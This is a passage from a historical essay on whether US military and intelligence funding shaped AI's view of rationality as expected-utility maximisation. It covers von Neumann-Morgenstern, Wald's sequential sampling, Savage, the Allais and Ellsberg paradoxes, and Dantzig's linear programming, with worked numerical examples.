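# How military and intelligence funding shaped the idea of rationality as expected-utility maximisation in AI

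## Expected utility, constrained optimisation and the agencies that paid for research on them

Expected utility theory is a mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. A decision-maker gives each possible outcome of an action a number, called its utility. Multiplying each utility by the outcome's probability and adding up the results gives the action's expected utility. On this account, an agent is rational if it picks the action with the highest expected utility.

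Much of artificial intelligence works with that definition. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes subjective expected utility, in which the probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief, as the field's de facto theory of rationality. Designers encode the behaviour they want in an objective function, then build an agent that maximises it on average. Machine learning mostly does the equivalent by minimising average loss, where a loss is a numerical penalty for a bad prediction or decision. *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk* (Holland and Tanabe, 2021) observes that "good" performance in machine learning nearly always means a small average loss.

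In the 1940s and 1950s the US armed forces paid for much of the mathematics behind expected-utility maximisation, while wartime code-breakers worked on related problems of evidence and probability. This history is the basis for the claim that the priorities of defence and intelligence agencies helped to make "rational" mean "maximises expected utility" in AI. *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (University of Chicago Press, 2013) examines the wider outlook, which historians call "Cold War rationality". The claim about influence is hard to test because "helped to make" could cover anything from paying a researcher's summer salary to changing an axiom of the theory.

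### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The standard argument for maximising expected utility comes from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Von Neumann was a Hungarian-born mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Morgenstern was an economist from Vienna who taught at Princeton University.

Their theorem concerns lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Write L ≽ M when an agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M, and L ~ M when it is indifferent between them. Write pL + (1 − p)N for the compound lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. Textbooks now give four axioms:

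- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, there is some probability p at which pL + (1 − p)N ~ M. Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- Independence: for any N, and any p above 0 and no greater than 1, L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N. Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred.

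An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function u, giving each outcome a number, such that

L ≽ M exactly when Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢu(xᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of outcome xᵢ under L and under M. The function is unique except for its zero and its unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperature. If u works, so does au + b for any positive a.

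The proof constructs the utility function by assigning utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. By continuity, for every outcome x in between, there is some probability u(x) at which the agent is indifferent between getting x for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability u(x) and the worst otherwise. Independence allows each outcome in a lottery to be replaced by its equivalent gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single gamble between best and worst. The probability of the best outcome is then Σ pᵢu(xᵢ), the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers the lottery for which it is higher. Von Neumann and Morgenstern expected readers to suspect that they had assumed the numerical scale they meant to derive, and replied that they had assumed only that people can combine imagined events with probabilities.

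The theorem derives a utility function from preferences that are already consistent. It provides no guidance on which preferences to have, so a saint and an arsonist can both satisfy the axioms. Neither has to calculate anything, as long as their choices fit them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that they had found no basis for comparing the utilities of different people, which matters when a planner acts on behalf of many. They also allowed that completeness might be unrealistic, since a person may be unable either to rank two options or to call them equal. They treated probability as a long-run frequency, but noted in a footnote that probability and preference could be axiomatised together. The statistician Leonard Savage did that in 1954, producing the subjective version of expected utility that AI uses.

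AI engineering tends to use the theorem in reverse. The designer first writes down a utility function, then builds a machine to maximise it, and the machine's preferences follow from that function. The axioms don't justify a function chosen this way. Ortega and colleagues add that for any policy, someone could construct an objective that makes it optimal, so a policy is optimal only relative to an objective. The mathematics therefore doesn't show who chose the objective or for what purpose, and a funder might well have influenced the choice.

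### Seventy-three tons

Suppose a supply planner must choose between an airlift that is certain to deliver 73 tons and a convoy that is equally likely to deliver 100 tons or 50.

If utility is tonnage, the convoy is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75, more than the airlift's 73, so the planner sends the convoy. But perhaps each extra ton matters less than the one before, because the first tons feed people and the last ones sit in a warehouse. A square-root utility has that property. With it, the airlift is worth √73 = 8.544 and the convoy 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √50 = 8.536, so the planner sends the airlift. The margin is small, because this planner values the convoy as much as 72.86 tons delivered for certain.

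Both planners satisfy every axiom, but an interviewer could find the difference between them by asking what chance of getting 100 tons instead of 50 would be just as good as 73 tons for certain. The planner who counts tonnage would answer 0.46, and the planner with the square-root utility would answer 0.503. On a scale where 100 tons has utility 1 and 50 tons has utility 0, each answer is that planner's utility for 73 tons. The convoy offers a 0.5 chance, so the first planner prefers it and the second narrowly prefers the certain 73 tons.

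The same calculation can favour a different option when the utility function u changes. If the supplies are for a garrison that will starve on less than 80 tons, a sensible utility is 1 for 80 tons or more and 0 for less. The airlift then has an expected utility of 0 and the convoy 0.5. If the garrison needs only 60 tons, the airlift is better, with an expected utility of 1 against the convoy's 0.5.

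Now add a budget. Constrained optimisation means finding the choice that makes one quantity as large or small as possible within stated limits. Here the problem becomes:

maximise Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) over the available plans, subject to cost ≤ B.

Suppose the airlift costs $60,000, the convoy costs $50,000 and the planner has $55,000. The planner with the square-root utility still prefers the airlift but cannot afford it, and so sends the convoy. The budget limit reverses the choice without changing the utility function.

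Expected utility and constrained optimisation are separate ideas. A planner can optimise under many constraints without using probabilities, and the Air Force planners of the 1940s largely did so. *New Mathematical Disciplines and Research in the Wake of World War II* (Kjeldsen, 2003) describes programmes in which training, maintenance, supply and combat all had to stay within the equipment available. The two ideas developed together after the war partly because the same mathematicians worked on both. At Princeton, a single seminar covered game theory and the new mathematics of planning.

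### Ancestors without a defence contract

The idea of maximising expected utility is far older than any of the agencies, and theories of subjective probability and optimal strategy also predate the Second World War. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli discussed a game in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and then collects 2ᴷ ducats, where K is the number of tosses. The expected payout is infinite, since every possible value of K adds 1 to the sum, but no sensible person would pay much to play. Bernoulli's remedy was to average the logarithm of the payout, which makes the game worth 4 ducats if the player's existing wealth is ignored. In 1926 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, showed how to recover a person's degrees of belief and utilities from their choices among bets. In 1928 von Neumann proved that in any finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player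 has a strategy, possibly a randomised one, that secures a certain average result whatever the opponent does. Leonard (2009), in *New Light on von Neumann*, traces the theorem's inspiration to chess and cards. In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti argued that degrees of belief are coherent only if no set of bets made on them is certain to lose.

Theory of Games and Economic Behavior (1944) is harder to tie to military interests. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote it during the war, and von Neumann had been a consultant to the Army's Ballistics Research Laboratory since 1937. But Kjeldsen reports that Morgenstern's diaries contain no reference to possible war applications, and the text supports this. Its opening pages are about exchange, monopoly and competition, and the preface, dated January 1943, places the main interest in economics and sociology. Leonard's explanation is more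 personal. He argues that von Neumann returned to games after a ten-year break, and turned to a mathematics of society, because he had watched from America as the Nazis destroyed the scientific world in which he came of age.

*Game Theory at Princeton, 1949-1955* (Shubik 2017) records only one outside financial contribution, a subsidy of $4,000. Princeton University Press insisted on it before it would risk publishing what Shubik, a student of Morgenstern's, concedes was an extremely large manuscript. Shubik does not name the donor. The Navy did support Morgenstern later. According to the entry *Morgenstern, Oskar* in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, the Office of Naval Research was the main sponsor of the econometrics programme he headed from 1948, four years after the book came out. The full axiomatic proof of the utility theorem was not printed until the second edition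 of 1947, but the first edition had already promised it. The unnamed donor leaves a small gap in the record, but nothing else suggests that a military patron commissioned the theorem or paid for it.

### The patrons

Most economists did not welcome *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Jacob Viner, a leading member of Princeton's economics department, often asked how game theory could help with economic life when it could not even solve chess. Mathematicians were more enthusiastic, and by then the armed forces were paying many of them.

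The Applied Mathematics Panel was set up at the end of 1942. Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation ran it, inside a civilian wartime organisation that gave research contracts to universities without putting the scientists under military command. The Panel's contractors included the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, the main subject of *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*.

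In 1946 the Navy set up the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which was the main sponsor of government-supported research in the United States for its first four years. Mina Rees, who had worked under Weaver at the panel, took charge of its mathematics. She said she had doubted that mathematicians would accept military funding in peacetime, but they did, and the terms were fairly generous. Although four-fifths of the annual spending went on applied mathematics and computing devices, more than a third of the contracts had theoretical aims.

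The Air Force's main contribution was RAND, a research organisation in Santa Monica that began in March 1946 as a project inside Douglas Aircraft and became an independent non-profit corporation in 1948. It recruited its first mathematicians mainly from Weaver's panel. According to Kjeldsen, RAND was the centre of mathematical research on games for about a decade. The Air Force also had its own planning group, Project SCOOP.

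ARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency (now DARPA), was founded in 1958, when much of the mathematics already existed, and became one of the main funders of early AI. The intelligence agencies' contribution had more to do with putting numbers on doubtful evidence than with deciding what to maximise. It began with the British code-breakers at Bletchley Park and continued in the United States with the Central Intelligence Agency, founded in 1947.

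These institutions shared people. Von Neumann advised RAND and sat on ONR's advisory board. The Princeton circle around game theory, which ONR partly funded, included two young mathematicians, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, who later helped found AI. Shubik remembers an evening playing a game that he, McCarthy, John Nash and two others had invented, in which nobody can win without betraying a partner. Nash betrayed McCarthy, who was furious and spent his last few moves on revenge. Nash objected that McCarthy could have predicted the betrayal with a little calculation. The anecdote shows that founders of AI met this style of reasoning early, but it is weak evidence that they carried it into their work on AI.

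### Four meanings of "shaped"

Seven episodes, from the inspection of wartime supplies to the training of language models, bear on the claim that military and intelligence funding shaped AI's idea of rationality. In each, a funder might have shaped that idea in any of four ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The Office of Naval Research's logistics project at Princeton, which ran from 1948 to 1972, illustrates all four.

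Funders can choose which problems researchers study. The logistics project was started by the armed forces, not by Albert Tucker, the mathematician who led it. Kjeldsen points out that its members could follow their own theoretical interests, as long as their questions belonged to game theory or the mathematics of planning.

Harold Kuhn, whose work the Navy funded, told Kjeldsen that the money went on summer salaries, conferences, guests and travel. He said that none of his work was secret and that the source of the money made no difference from day to day. Funding on these terms can make one field grow faster than neighbouring fields without influencing any particular theorem.

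Funders can alter the content of a theory, meaning its axioms, its central concepts or its idea of what counts as a solution. This is the strongest reading of "shaped" and the hardest to establish. The historian Philip Mirowski argues that the military connection held game theory back by fixing attention on the minimax solution. In that solution, each side secures the best result it can guarantee against a hostile opponent. Kjeldsen is not convinced, and observes that Nash, himself a RAND consultant in the early 1950s, published the equilibrium concept that is now central to the subject in 1950. Kjeldsen also argues that what follows from a set of axioms does not depend on who is paying, but concedes that the context might influence which axioms people choose. This is a large concession for expected utility, because the debate over it is largely about axioms.

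Finally, funding agencies can spread the theory through journals, courses, conferences and jobs. Fred Rigby, who led the logistics project for ONR, later called management science "our invention, in quite a real sense". The military also financed one of the main journals, the *Naval Research Logistics Quarterly*.

Only this last meaning has much support in the case of the 1944 book, and even it needs qualifying. Shubik divides the book into four separate parts, including the theory of measurable utility and the theory of two-person zero-sum games. RAND and ONR certainly spread the game theory, but their enthusiasm for it is not in itself evidence that they cared about the utility axioms.

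## Wartime inspection sampling and the theory of statistical decisions

Leonard Savage's subjective expected utility has closer ties to the war than von Neumann and Morgenstern's book does. During the war Savage worked in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, a contractor of Warren Weaver's Applied Mathematics Panel. He set out his theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which he wrote to finish a project that a colleague in the group, Abraham Wald, had begun. Wald, a mathematician, had come to America in 1938 as a refugee from Austria. His best-known wartime result began with a naval officer's complaint about wasted shells.

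### Captain Schuyler's complaint

W. Allen Wallis, the group's director of research, published a memoir about it in 1980, and Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) reproduces long passages from the memoir. Besides Wald and Savage, the members included the statistician Harold Hotelling and the economist Milton Friedman. About 30 young women, most of them mathematics graduates of Hunter College or Vassar, did the computing.

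Weaver recruited the group in the summer of 1942 to turn a difficult British theory of air combat into something American officers could use. One early job was to compare eight .50-calibre guns with four 20-millimetre guns as the armament of a fighter attacking a bomber from behind. Nobody knew exactly how vulnerable the bomber was, so the statisticians tried five assumptions about it. The .50-calibre guns came out ahead under four of them and the 20-millimetre guns under the fifth. Weaver admitted that this settled nothing, but it did show the officers that they needed to find out how vulnerable the bomber was. According to *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, the mathematicians offered such models as aids to choosing and did not believe they described combat accurately. Their customers often had to make decisions before the evidence was complete.

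In early 1943, Garret Schuyler, a Navy captain, brought Wallis a problem about comparing two designs of shell. The Navy fired them in pairs and counted how often each did better. The standard method was to fix the number of firings in advance, perhaps 1,000, and call one design superior if it won more than 53% of them. Schuyler objected that an experienced ordnance officer could often see the answer after a few hundred rounds. Weaver remembered him complaining that the tests took so long, and used so many shells, that the country could lose the war before one was over (Giocoli, 2011, *From Wald to Savage*).

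Factory inspectors also thought they could justifiably stop inspecting a production lot early when the results looked clear. But an inspector who looks at the tally after every item, and stops as soon as it seems decisive, has many opportunities to be misled by random variation. The Navy wanted to know whether inspectors could legitimately stop early and, if so, what rule they should follow.

Wallis and Friedman suspected that a test with no fixed length could be as reliable as the standard ones and use fewer shells. They discussed whether to give the idea away. Friedman thought it might be bigger than anything either of them would ever find again, but Wallis doubted that they had the mathematics for it, and both knew that they might get little credit. They got permission to consult Wald, whose time their superiors considered too valuable to waste. Wald was noncommittal at the first meeting.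 He telephoned the next day to say that the idea made sense but that such tests would probably be less powerful than existing ones. A day later he called again to say that the tests existed, that they were more powerful, and that he could explain how to make them. This day-by-day account relies on Wallis's memory seven years later, in a letter of 1950, but Wald's own historical note also dates the test to April 1943.

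### A running score

Suppose a batch of shells is acceptable if 5% are defective and bad if 15% are. The inspector will tolerate a 5% chance of rejecting an acceptable batch and a 5% chance of accepting a bad one. Wald's method, the sequential probability ratio test, works as follows.

The inspector draws one item at a time. After each, he divides the probability of the results so far if the lot is bad by their probability if it is acceptable. A defective item is three times as probable from a bad lot (0.15/0.05), so it multiplies this ratio by 3. A sound item multiplies it by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so he can keep a running score, adding 1.099 for each defective item and subtracting 0.111 for each sound one.

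He stops when the ratio is high enough or low enough, and the two error rates fix what counts as enough. Call the upper threshold A. Every run of results that ends in rejection is at least A times as probable from a bad lot as from an acceptable one. Adding up all such runs, the chance of rejecting a bad lot must be at least A times the chance of rejecting an acceptable lot. The inspector wants the first chance to be 0.95 and the second 0.05, so A can be at most 0.95/0.05 = 19. The same argument for acceptance gives a lower threshold of at least 1/19. As Lewis (1992), in *An examination of the performance of a natural truncation point*, explains, Wald showed that the inspector can safely use these limits as the thresholds themselves. The logarithm of 19 is 2.944, which gives the rule:

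- If the score reaches +2.944, reject the lot.
- If it reaches −2.944, accept the lot.
- Otherwise, draw another item.

The inspector rejects the lot after three defectives in a row, which bring the score to 3.296, but not after two, which bring it only to 2.197. Accepting the lot takes 27 sound items in a row, as 26 fall just short. One defective cancels almost ten sound items, so if a single defective appears near the start, the inspector cannot accept the lot until the 38th item. Wald also showed how inspectors could avoid the arithmetic by plotting the number of defectives against the number of items on a chart with two parallel lines and stopping when the plot touched either line.

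By Wald's formula, the test takes about 52 items on average when 5% of the lot is defective and about 38 when 15% is. A test of fixed size with the same error rates needs a little over 90. Lewis puts the possible saving at as much as 50%. But the number of items varies widely and has no upper limit. Lots with about 9% defective need the most items, 71 on average, because the evidence favours neither hypothesis. Wald suggested cutting off very long tests, but warned that this would change the error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true.

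It is clear who paid for this work. The US government's catalogue of publications lists the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the Panel's parent body, as a corporate author of *Sequential tests of statistical hypotheses* (Wald, 1945). The Statistical Research Group also submitted a practical manual, *Sequential analysis of statistical data, applications*, to the Panel. Wald could not publish until 1945 because the National Defense Research Committee thought the method useful enough to keep from the enemy.

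The Navy's question gave statisticians a reason to treat each observation as an expense, but the idea didn't depend on that question alone. The encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* describes a closely related multi-stage sampling scheme that Bartky published in 1943, and related wartime work in Britain, where the code-breakers at Bletchley Park were also adding up evidence item by item. The war made it valuable in several places to stop sampling early, and it gave Wald a practical test of a theory he had already sketched.

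### Wald's theory of decisions

Wald had published the outline of that theory in 1939. He proposed treating every statistical problem as a choice of action. The statistician has a set of acts and a set of possible states of the world, one of which is true. A loss function gives a number for the harm each act would do in each state. An experiment provides some evidence about the state, and a decision function assigns an act to every possible result of the experiment. The aim is to find a decision function that keeps the expected loss small.

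The difficulty is that the expected loss of a rule depends on the true state, which the statistician does not know. Suppose that a buyer must decide about a lot without inspecting it, and that the losses are these:

| | Acceptable lot | Bad lot |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 100 |
| Reject | 20 | 0 |

Wald's main suggestion was the minimax rule, which is to make the largest possible loss as small as possible. Suppose a buyer would lose 100 by accepting a bad lot and 20 by rejecting a good one. If he follows the rule, he rejects. He can do slightly better by rolling a die and accepting only on a six. His expected loss is then 16.7 whether the lot is good or bad.

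A buyer who has probabilities for the states can instead minimise average loss, which is the same as maximising expected utility if utility is the negative of loss. If he thinks that one lot in ten is bad, accepting has an expected loss of 10 and rejecting has one of 18, so he accepts. If he thinks that one lot in six is bad, both acts have an expected loss of 16.7, which is the minimax figure. The cautious buyer with the die therefore behaves as if he were minimising average loss and believed that one lot in six was bad, the belief that makes his lowest achievable average loss as high as possible.

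In 1947 Wald proved the complete class theorem. Under fairly broad conditions, for any decision function there is one that does at least as well in every state and minimises average loss for some set of prior probabilities. Statisticians can therefore limit themselves to rules of this kind without doing worse in any state, even if they have no beliefs about the states. Wald did not think that such probabilities need exist, and he said repeatedly that he used them as mathematical tools.

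The theorem leaves open which probabilities to use, and so which of the surviving rules to pick. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, sees no clearly best way of choosing among acts when none is at least as good as another in every state. A planner can average over states using subjective probabilities, but Wald's mathematics does not require this. The planner can instead maximise the worst result or minimise the largest regret, meaning the gap between what an act yields in a state and the most that any act could have yielded there.

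The military contributed less to statistical decision theory than the Columbia story suggests. Wald's 1939 paper already contained the loss function, the minimax rule and the use of prior probabilities, and it came out before the wartime research agencies existed. Mirowski's complaint that military patrons fixed game theory on minimax therefore doesn't easily apply to statistics. Giocoli traces the idea of counting the cost of errors and experiments further back, to William Gosset, who wrote as "Student" and worked for the Guinness brewery. The 1939 paper didn't cover experiments with more than one stage, which Wald added after Schuyler's question. He then took the idea of statistics as a game against Nature from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. He conceded that Nature can hardly want to maximise anyone's losses, but thought it not unreasonable to act as if it did.

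The loss function comes from outside the theory. Wald wrote in 1939 that choosing it is not a matter of mathematics or statistics. In naval inspection, the Navy decides how much worse a dud shell is than a wasted one. Ronald Fisher, the most prominent statistician of the time, refused to weigh errors in scientific inference by their consequences, because he did not believe anyone could evaluate those consequences. By Fisher's standard, Wald had turned a theory of inference into a theory of action, which suited inspectors better than scientists.

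### Savage's failed project

Savage wanted to complete Wald's programme. He argued in 1949 that statisticians needed a rigorous account of rational behaviour if they were to act as rational decision-makers. Before Wald died in December 1950, Savage wrote a review of his last book that restated the theory for a wider audience in terms of acts, states and consequences, using the example of whether to carry an umbrella. The example did not involve sampling, and Giocoli considers this the point at which the argument moved from statistics to decisions in general.

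In the review, Savage also defended minimax as a rule for groups. Following de Finetti, he held that an individual always has some degree of belief about the states and so doesn't need the rule. A group whose members disagree may need it as a compromise that keeps "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion" as small as possible. He rejected the version of minimax that is based only on the worst outcome and ignores regret, because a single state that is ruinous whatever the statistician does can then determine the choice, regardless of the evidence.

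*The Foundations of Statistics* was supposed to join the two lines of thought. The first seven chapters set out subjective expected utility. An agent has preferences among acts, where an act is anything that assigns a consequence to each state. If the preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, there is exactly one probability function P, and one utility function u (apart from its zero and unit), such that

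f ≽ g exactly when Σ P(s)u(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s)u(g(s)),

where f and g are acts and the sums run over the states s. Where von Neumann and Morgenstern had taken the probabilities as given, Savage derived them from choices. If someone would rather win $100 on rain tomorrow than on a coin landing heads, she considers rain more probable than heads. Savage thought it pointless to ask people how probable things felt. He preferred to ask how they would choose in a specific situation.

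Savage's theory relies mainly on the sure-thing principle. His example is a businessman who is thinking of buying a property shortly before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he should buy without waiting for the result. The corresponding axiom is stricter. It requires that if two acts have the same consequences whenever a certain event happens, those shared consequences should not affect which act a person prefers. The axiom plays the same role for acts as the independence axiom does for lotteries.

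Savage promised to use the rest of the book to justify the standard methods of statistics as decisions, first by minimax and then by his own theory. He partly succeeded for estimates of a single number but failed for interval estimation, in which a statistician reports a range of values. Someone who has to act on one value gains nothing from a range around it except the satisfaction of what Savage called "idle curiosity". The book ends without a conclusion. By 1961 Savage was calling the minimax theory of statistics an acknowledged failure, and in the 1972 preface he remarked that only Freud could explain how his promise had survived so many revisions of the manuscript.

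Giocoli argues that economists' standard theory of rationality was a by-product of Savage's attempt to rescue conventional statistics, and that it remained in use after that attempt ended. This makes it hard to believe that a patron commissioned the theory. Government money paid for Savage's introduction to these problems, and secrecy delayed two papers from his time in the group until 1947. But his wartime salary doesn't establish who paid for a book that appeared nine years after the war. Savage's reasons for demoting minimax concerned the meaning of probability, and his main new source was de Finetti's pre-war work.

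Military influence is easier to find in the way the theory spread. Giocoli conjectures that economists picked it up partly through American business schools. At Carnegie's new school of industrial administration, scholars taught managers decision techniques they had developed while doing operations research for the armed forces. The Ford Foundation was the main funder of this kind of reform. Wallis became dean of the business school at Chicago, where Savage taught. At Harvard Business School, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed their own Bayesian decision theory because standard statistics gave managers so little help with decisions. Raiffa, whose background was in game theory and operations research, turned game trees into the decision trees that managers and engineers still draw. The people and habits of wartime research reached the business schools, though by then much of the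 money was civilian.

### Allais's lotteries

The French economist Maurice Allais published the first of two famous objections in 1953, in a paper whose title announced a critique of the axioms of the "American school". He had already tried the problem on Savage. Savage's version uses dollars and a lottery with 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
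| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because they don't want to risk a certain fortune. They also prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because they will probably win nothing either way and may as well try for the larger prize. No utility function allows both preferences. Write u(0), u(0.5) and u(2.5) for the utilities of the three prizes, in millions. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that

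u(0.5) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(2.5) + 0.89u(0.5),

and subtracting 0.89u(0.5) from both sides leaves

0.11u(0.5) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(2.5).

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means that

0.90u(0) + 0.10u(2.5) > 0.11u(0.5) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) leaves

0.01u(0) + 0.10u(2.5) > 0.11u(0.5).

The second result contradicts the first, whatever the three utilities are.

Savage had given the inconsistent answers himself, and admitted in his book that he still found them attractive. He replied by comparing the gambles ticket by ticket in the table. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in Gambles 1 and 2, and the same in Gambles 3 and 4, so they can't be a reason for choosing either way. The first 11 tickets offer the same choice in both pairs, between $500,000 for certain and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. Savage decided he would take the certain money. He therefore changed his mind about the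 second pair, and said he had corrected an error.

Whether it was an error depends on whether what would have happened with the other 89 tickets can matter. Someone who draws ticket 1 in Gamble 2 has turned down a certain fortune, and may feel much worse than someone who draws it in Gamble 4. A defender of expected utility can answer that "nothing, after turning down a certain fortune" is a different outcome from plain "nothing" and should have its own utility. That removes the contradiction, but if the theorist may redescribe outcomes freely, the axioms no longer rule out any pattern of choice.

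### Ellsberg's urn

The other objection came from within military research. Daniel Ellsberg had begun the work at Harvard, but he was an analyst at RAND when he published "Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms" in 1961. The paper concerns probabilities, which Allais had taken as given.

An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and each winning bet pays $100. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In each case they choose the bet whose chances they know, which are 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for black or yellow.

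Since the prize is the same throughout, its utility cancels out and only the probabilities matter. Preferring red to black means that P(red) > P(black). Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means that

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow),

and so P(black) > P(red). No degrees of belief satisfy both conditions, and changing the utility function can't help. The choices also break the sure-thing principle, because the second pair of bets differs from the first only in what happens if the ball is yellow, and within each pair yellow pays the same.

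Ellsberg put such questions to colleagues and other theorists informally, rather than in a controlled experiment. He reported that some violated the axioms cheerfully, including Norman Dalkey, who also worked at RAND, while others felt guilty and went back to think again. Savage was among those who wanted to keep choices that violated the axioms, and Ellsberg added that he had been reluctant to test him again. The fact that the axioms' best-known critic worked at RAND suggests that Air Force money did not simply buy support for them.

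### Repairs and norms

Later theorists changed the formula to accommodate these choices. In the maxmin expected utility of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989), an agent who can't settle on one set of probabilities keeps a range of them and picks the act whose lowest expected utility within that range is highest. In Ellsberg's urn, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The worst-case chance of winning is therefore 1/3 for a bet on red, 0 for black, 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "black or yellow", so the rule leads to the usual choices. Manski calls criteria of this type hybrids because they combine averaging with a concern for the worst case, which was part of Wald's approach that Savage had tried to leave behind.

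Risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak defended in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), can account for the choices in Allais's paradox. It starts from the utility of a gamble's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might square the probability. If Allais's three prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, Gamble 1 is worth 1 and Gamble 2 is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.990, so the agent takes the certain money. Gamble 3 is worth 0.11² = 0.012 and Gamble 4 is worth 2 × 0.10² = 0.020, so she also chooses Gamble 4. She understands the odds, but cares about how the possible results are spread as well as their average.

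Savage's defenders can accept the evidence about what people choose and still keep his axioms, because he never offered them as a description of behaviour. Giocoli emphasises that they were rules for statisticians, which Savage compared to logic and wanted to use "to police my own decisions for consistency". On this view, violations no more refute the axioms than mistakes in sums refute arithmetic. The defence is reasonable, but it relies on people recognising their choices as mistakes once they understand the axiom they have violated. Savage did so with Allais's lotteries, but many others did not. In "Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?" (1974), the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky explained the axiom to people who had violated it, and many went on violating it. Ellsberg's respondents included professional decision theorists, who already understood the axioms. Their persistence doesn't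 prove Savage wrong, but it means his axioms need a better argument than the claim that anyone who thinks clearly will accept them.

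## Air Force planning at RAND: what to maximise, and for whom

Savage's theory is about one person who already has preferences. While he was developing it, the US Air Force had to schedule thousands of items without an explicit statement of what the schedules were meant to achieve.

In 1946 George Dantzig, a mathematician who had planned with desk calculators at the Pentagon during the war, was advising the Air Force Comptroller and looking for a university job. To keep him, his colleagues challenged him to mechanise the planning. Dantzig (1981), in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, recalls that they wanted a faster way to compute a timed schedule of deployment, training and supply, which the military called a program. Gass and Harris (2001), in *Project SCOOP*, place his solution within the Air Force research project Scientific Computation of Optimal Programs (SCOOP).

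Dantzig started from the economist Wassily Leontief's model of the American economy, which records how much each industry uses of every other industry's product and has one process for each product. The Air Force could usually get the same result in several ways, so Dantzig added alternative activities, and then needed a way to choose among them. "Initially there was no objective function," he wrote. Planners followed ground rules from their superiors instead. He attributed this to the number of possible plans. There are more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways to assign 70 men to 70 jobs, and until someone could search that many, there was little point in defining exactly what made one the best.

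In mid-1947 Dantzig decided to discard the ground rules and write down an explicit objective. In *Linear Programming*, he later compared the ground rules with expert systems, the AI programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. He thought that without a stated goal, means had turned into ends. He wrote that a commander will say the goal is to win the war, but when pressed, a Navy man will say battleships and an Air Force general will say bombers. The complaint is fair, but it also applies in part to objective functions. A planner who maximises tons delivered has still chosen a means of winning the war, though one that is easier to count.

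### From corner to corner

A linear program has the general form:

maximise c·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0.

Here x is a list of activity levels, such as how many flights of each type to make. The list c gives the value of one unit of each activity, so the objective function, c·x, is the total value. Each row of the table A gives how much of one resource a unit of each activity uses, and b gives the amounts available. Resource use and output are proportional to activity levels, so doubling the flights doubles the fuel used and the tonnage delivered.

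Suppose a planner has 40 crews and 60 loads of fuel for one day. A large aircraft carries 10 tons and burns 3 loads. A small one carries 4 tons and burns 1 load. Each flight occupies a crew for the day. With x₁ large flights and x₂ small ones, the problem is:

maximise 10x₁ + 4x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 40, 3x₁ + x₂ ≤ 60 and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0.

On a graph, the plans that stay within the limits fill a four-sided region, and all the plans that deliver a given tonnage lie on a straight line. If the planner slides that line towards higher tonnages, it last touches the region at a corner or along an edge between two corners. So the planner only needs to compare the corners, which are no flights (0 tons), 20 large flights (200 tons), 10 large and 30 small (220 tons), and 40 small (160 tons).

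With hundreds of activities there are too many corners to list. Dantzig's simplex method starts at one corner and keeps moving along an edge to a better one until no edge leads to an improvement. In the example, the planner starts with no flights and adds large ones, which carry 10 tons each, until the fuel runs out at 20. Cancelling one large flight then frees enough fuel for three small ones, which carry 12 tons in total. The planner can do this ten times before running out of crews, and arrives at 10 large and 30 small flights. To go further he would have to replace large flights with small ones one for one, losing 6 tons each time, so he stops. Because the region has no dents, a corner that is better than its neighbours is also the best plan overall.

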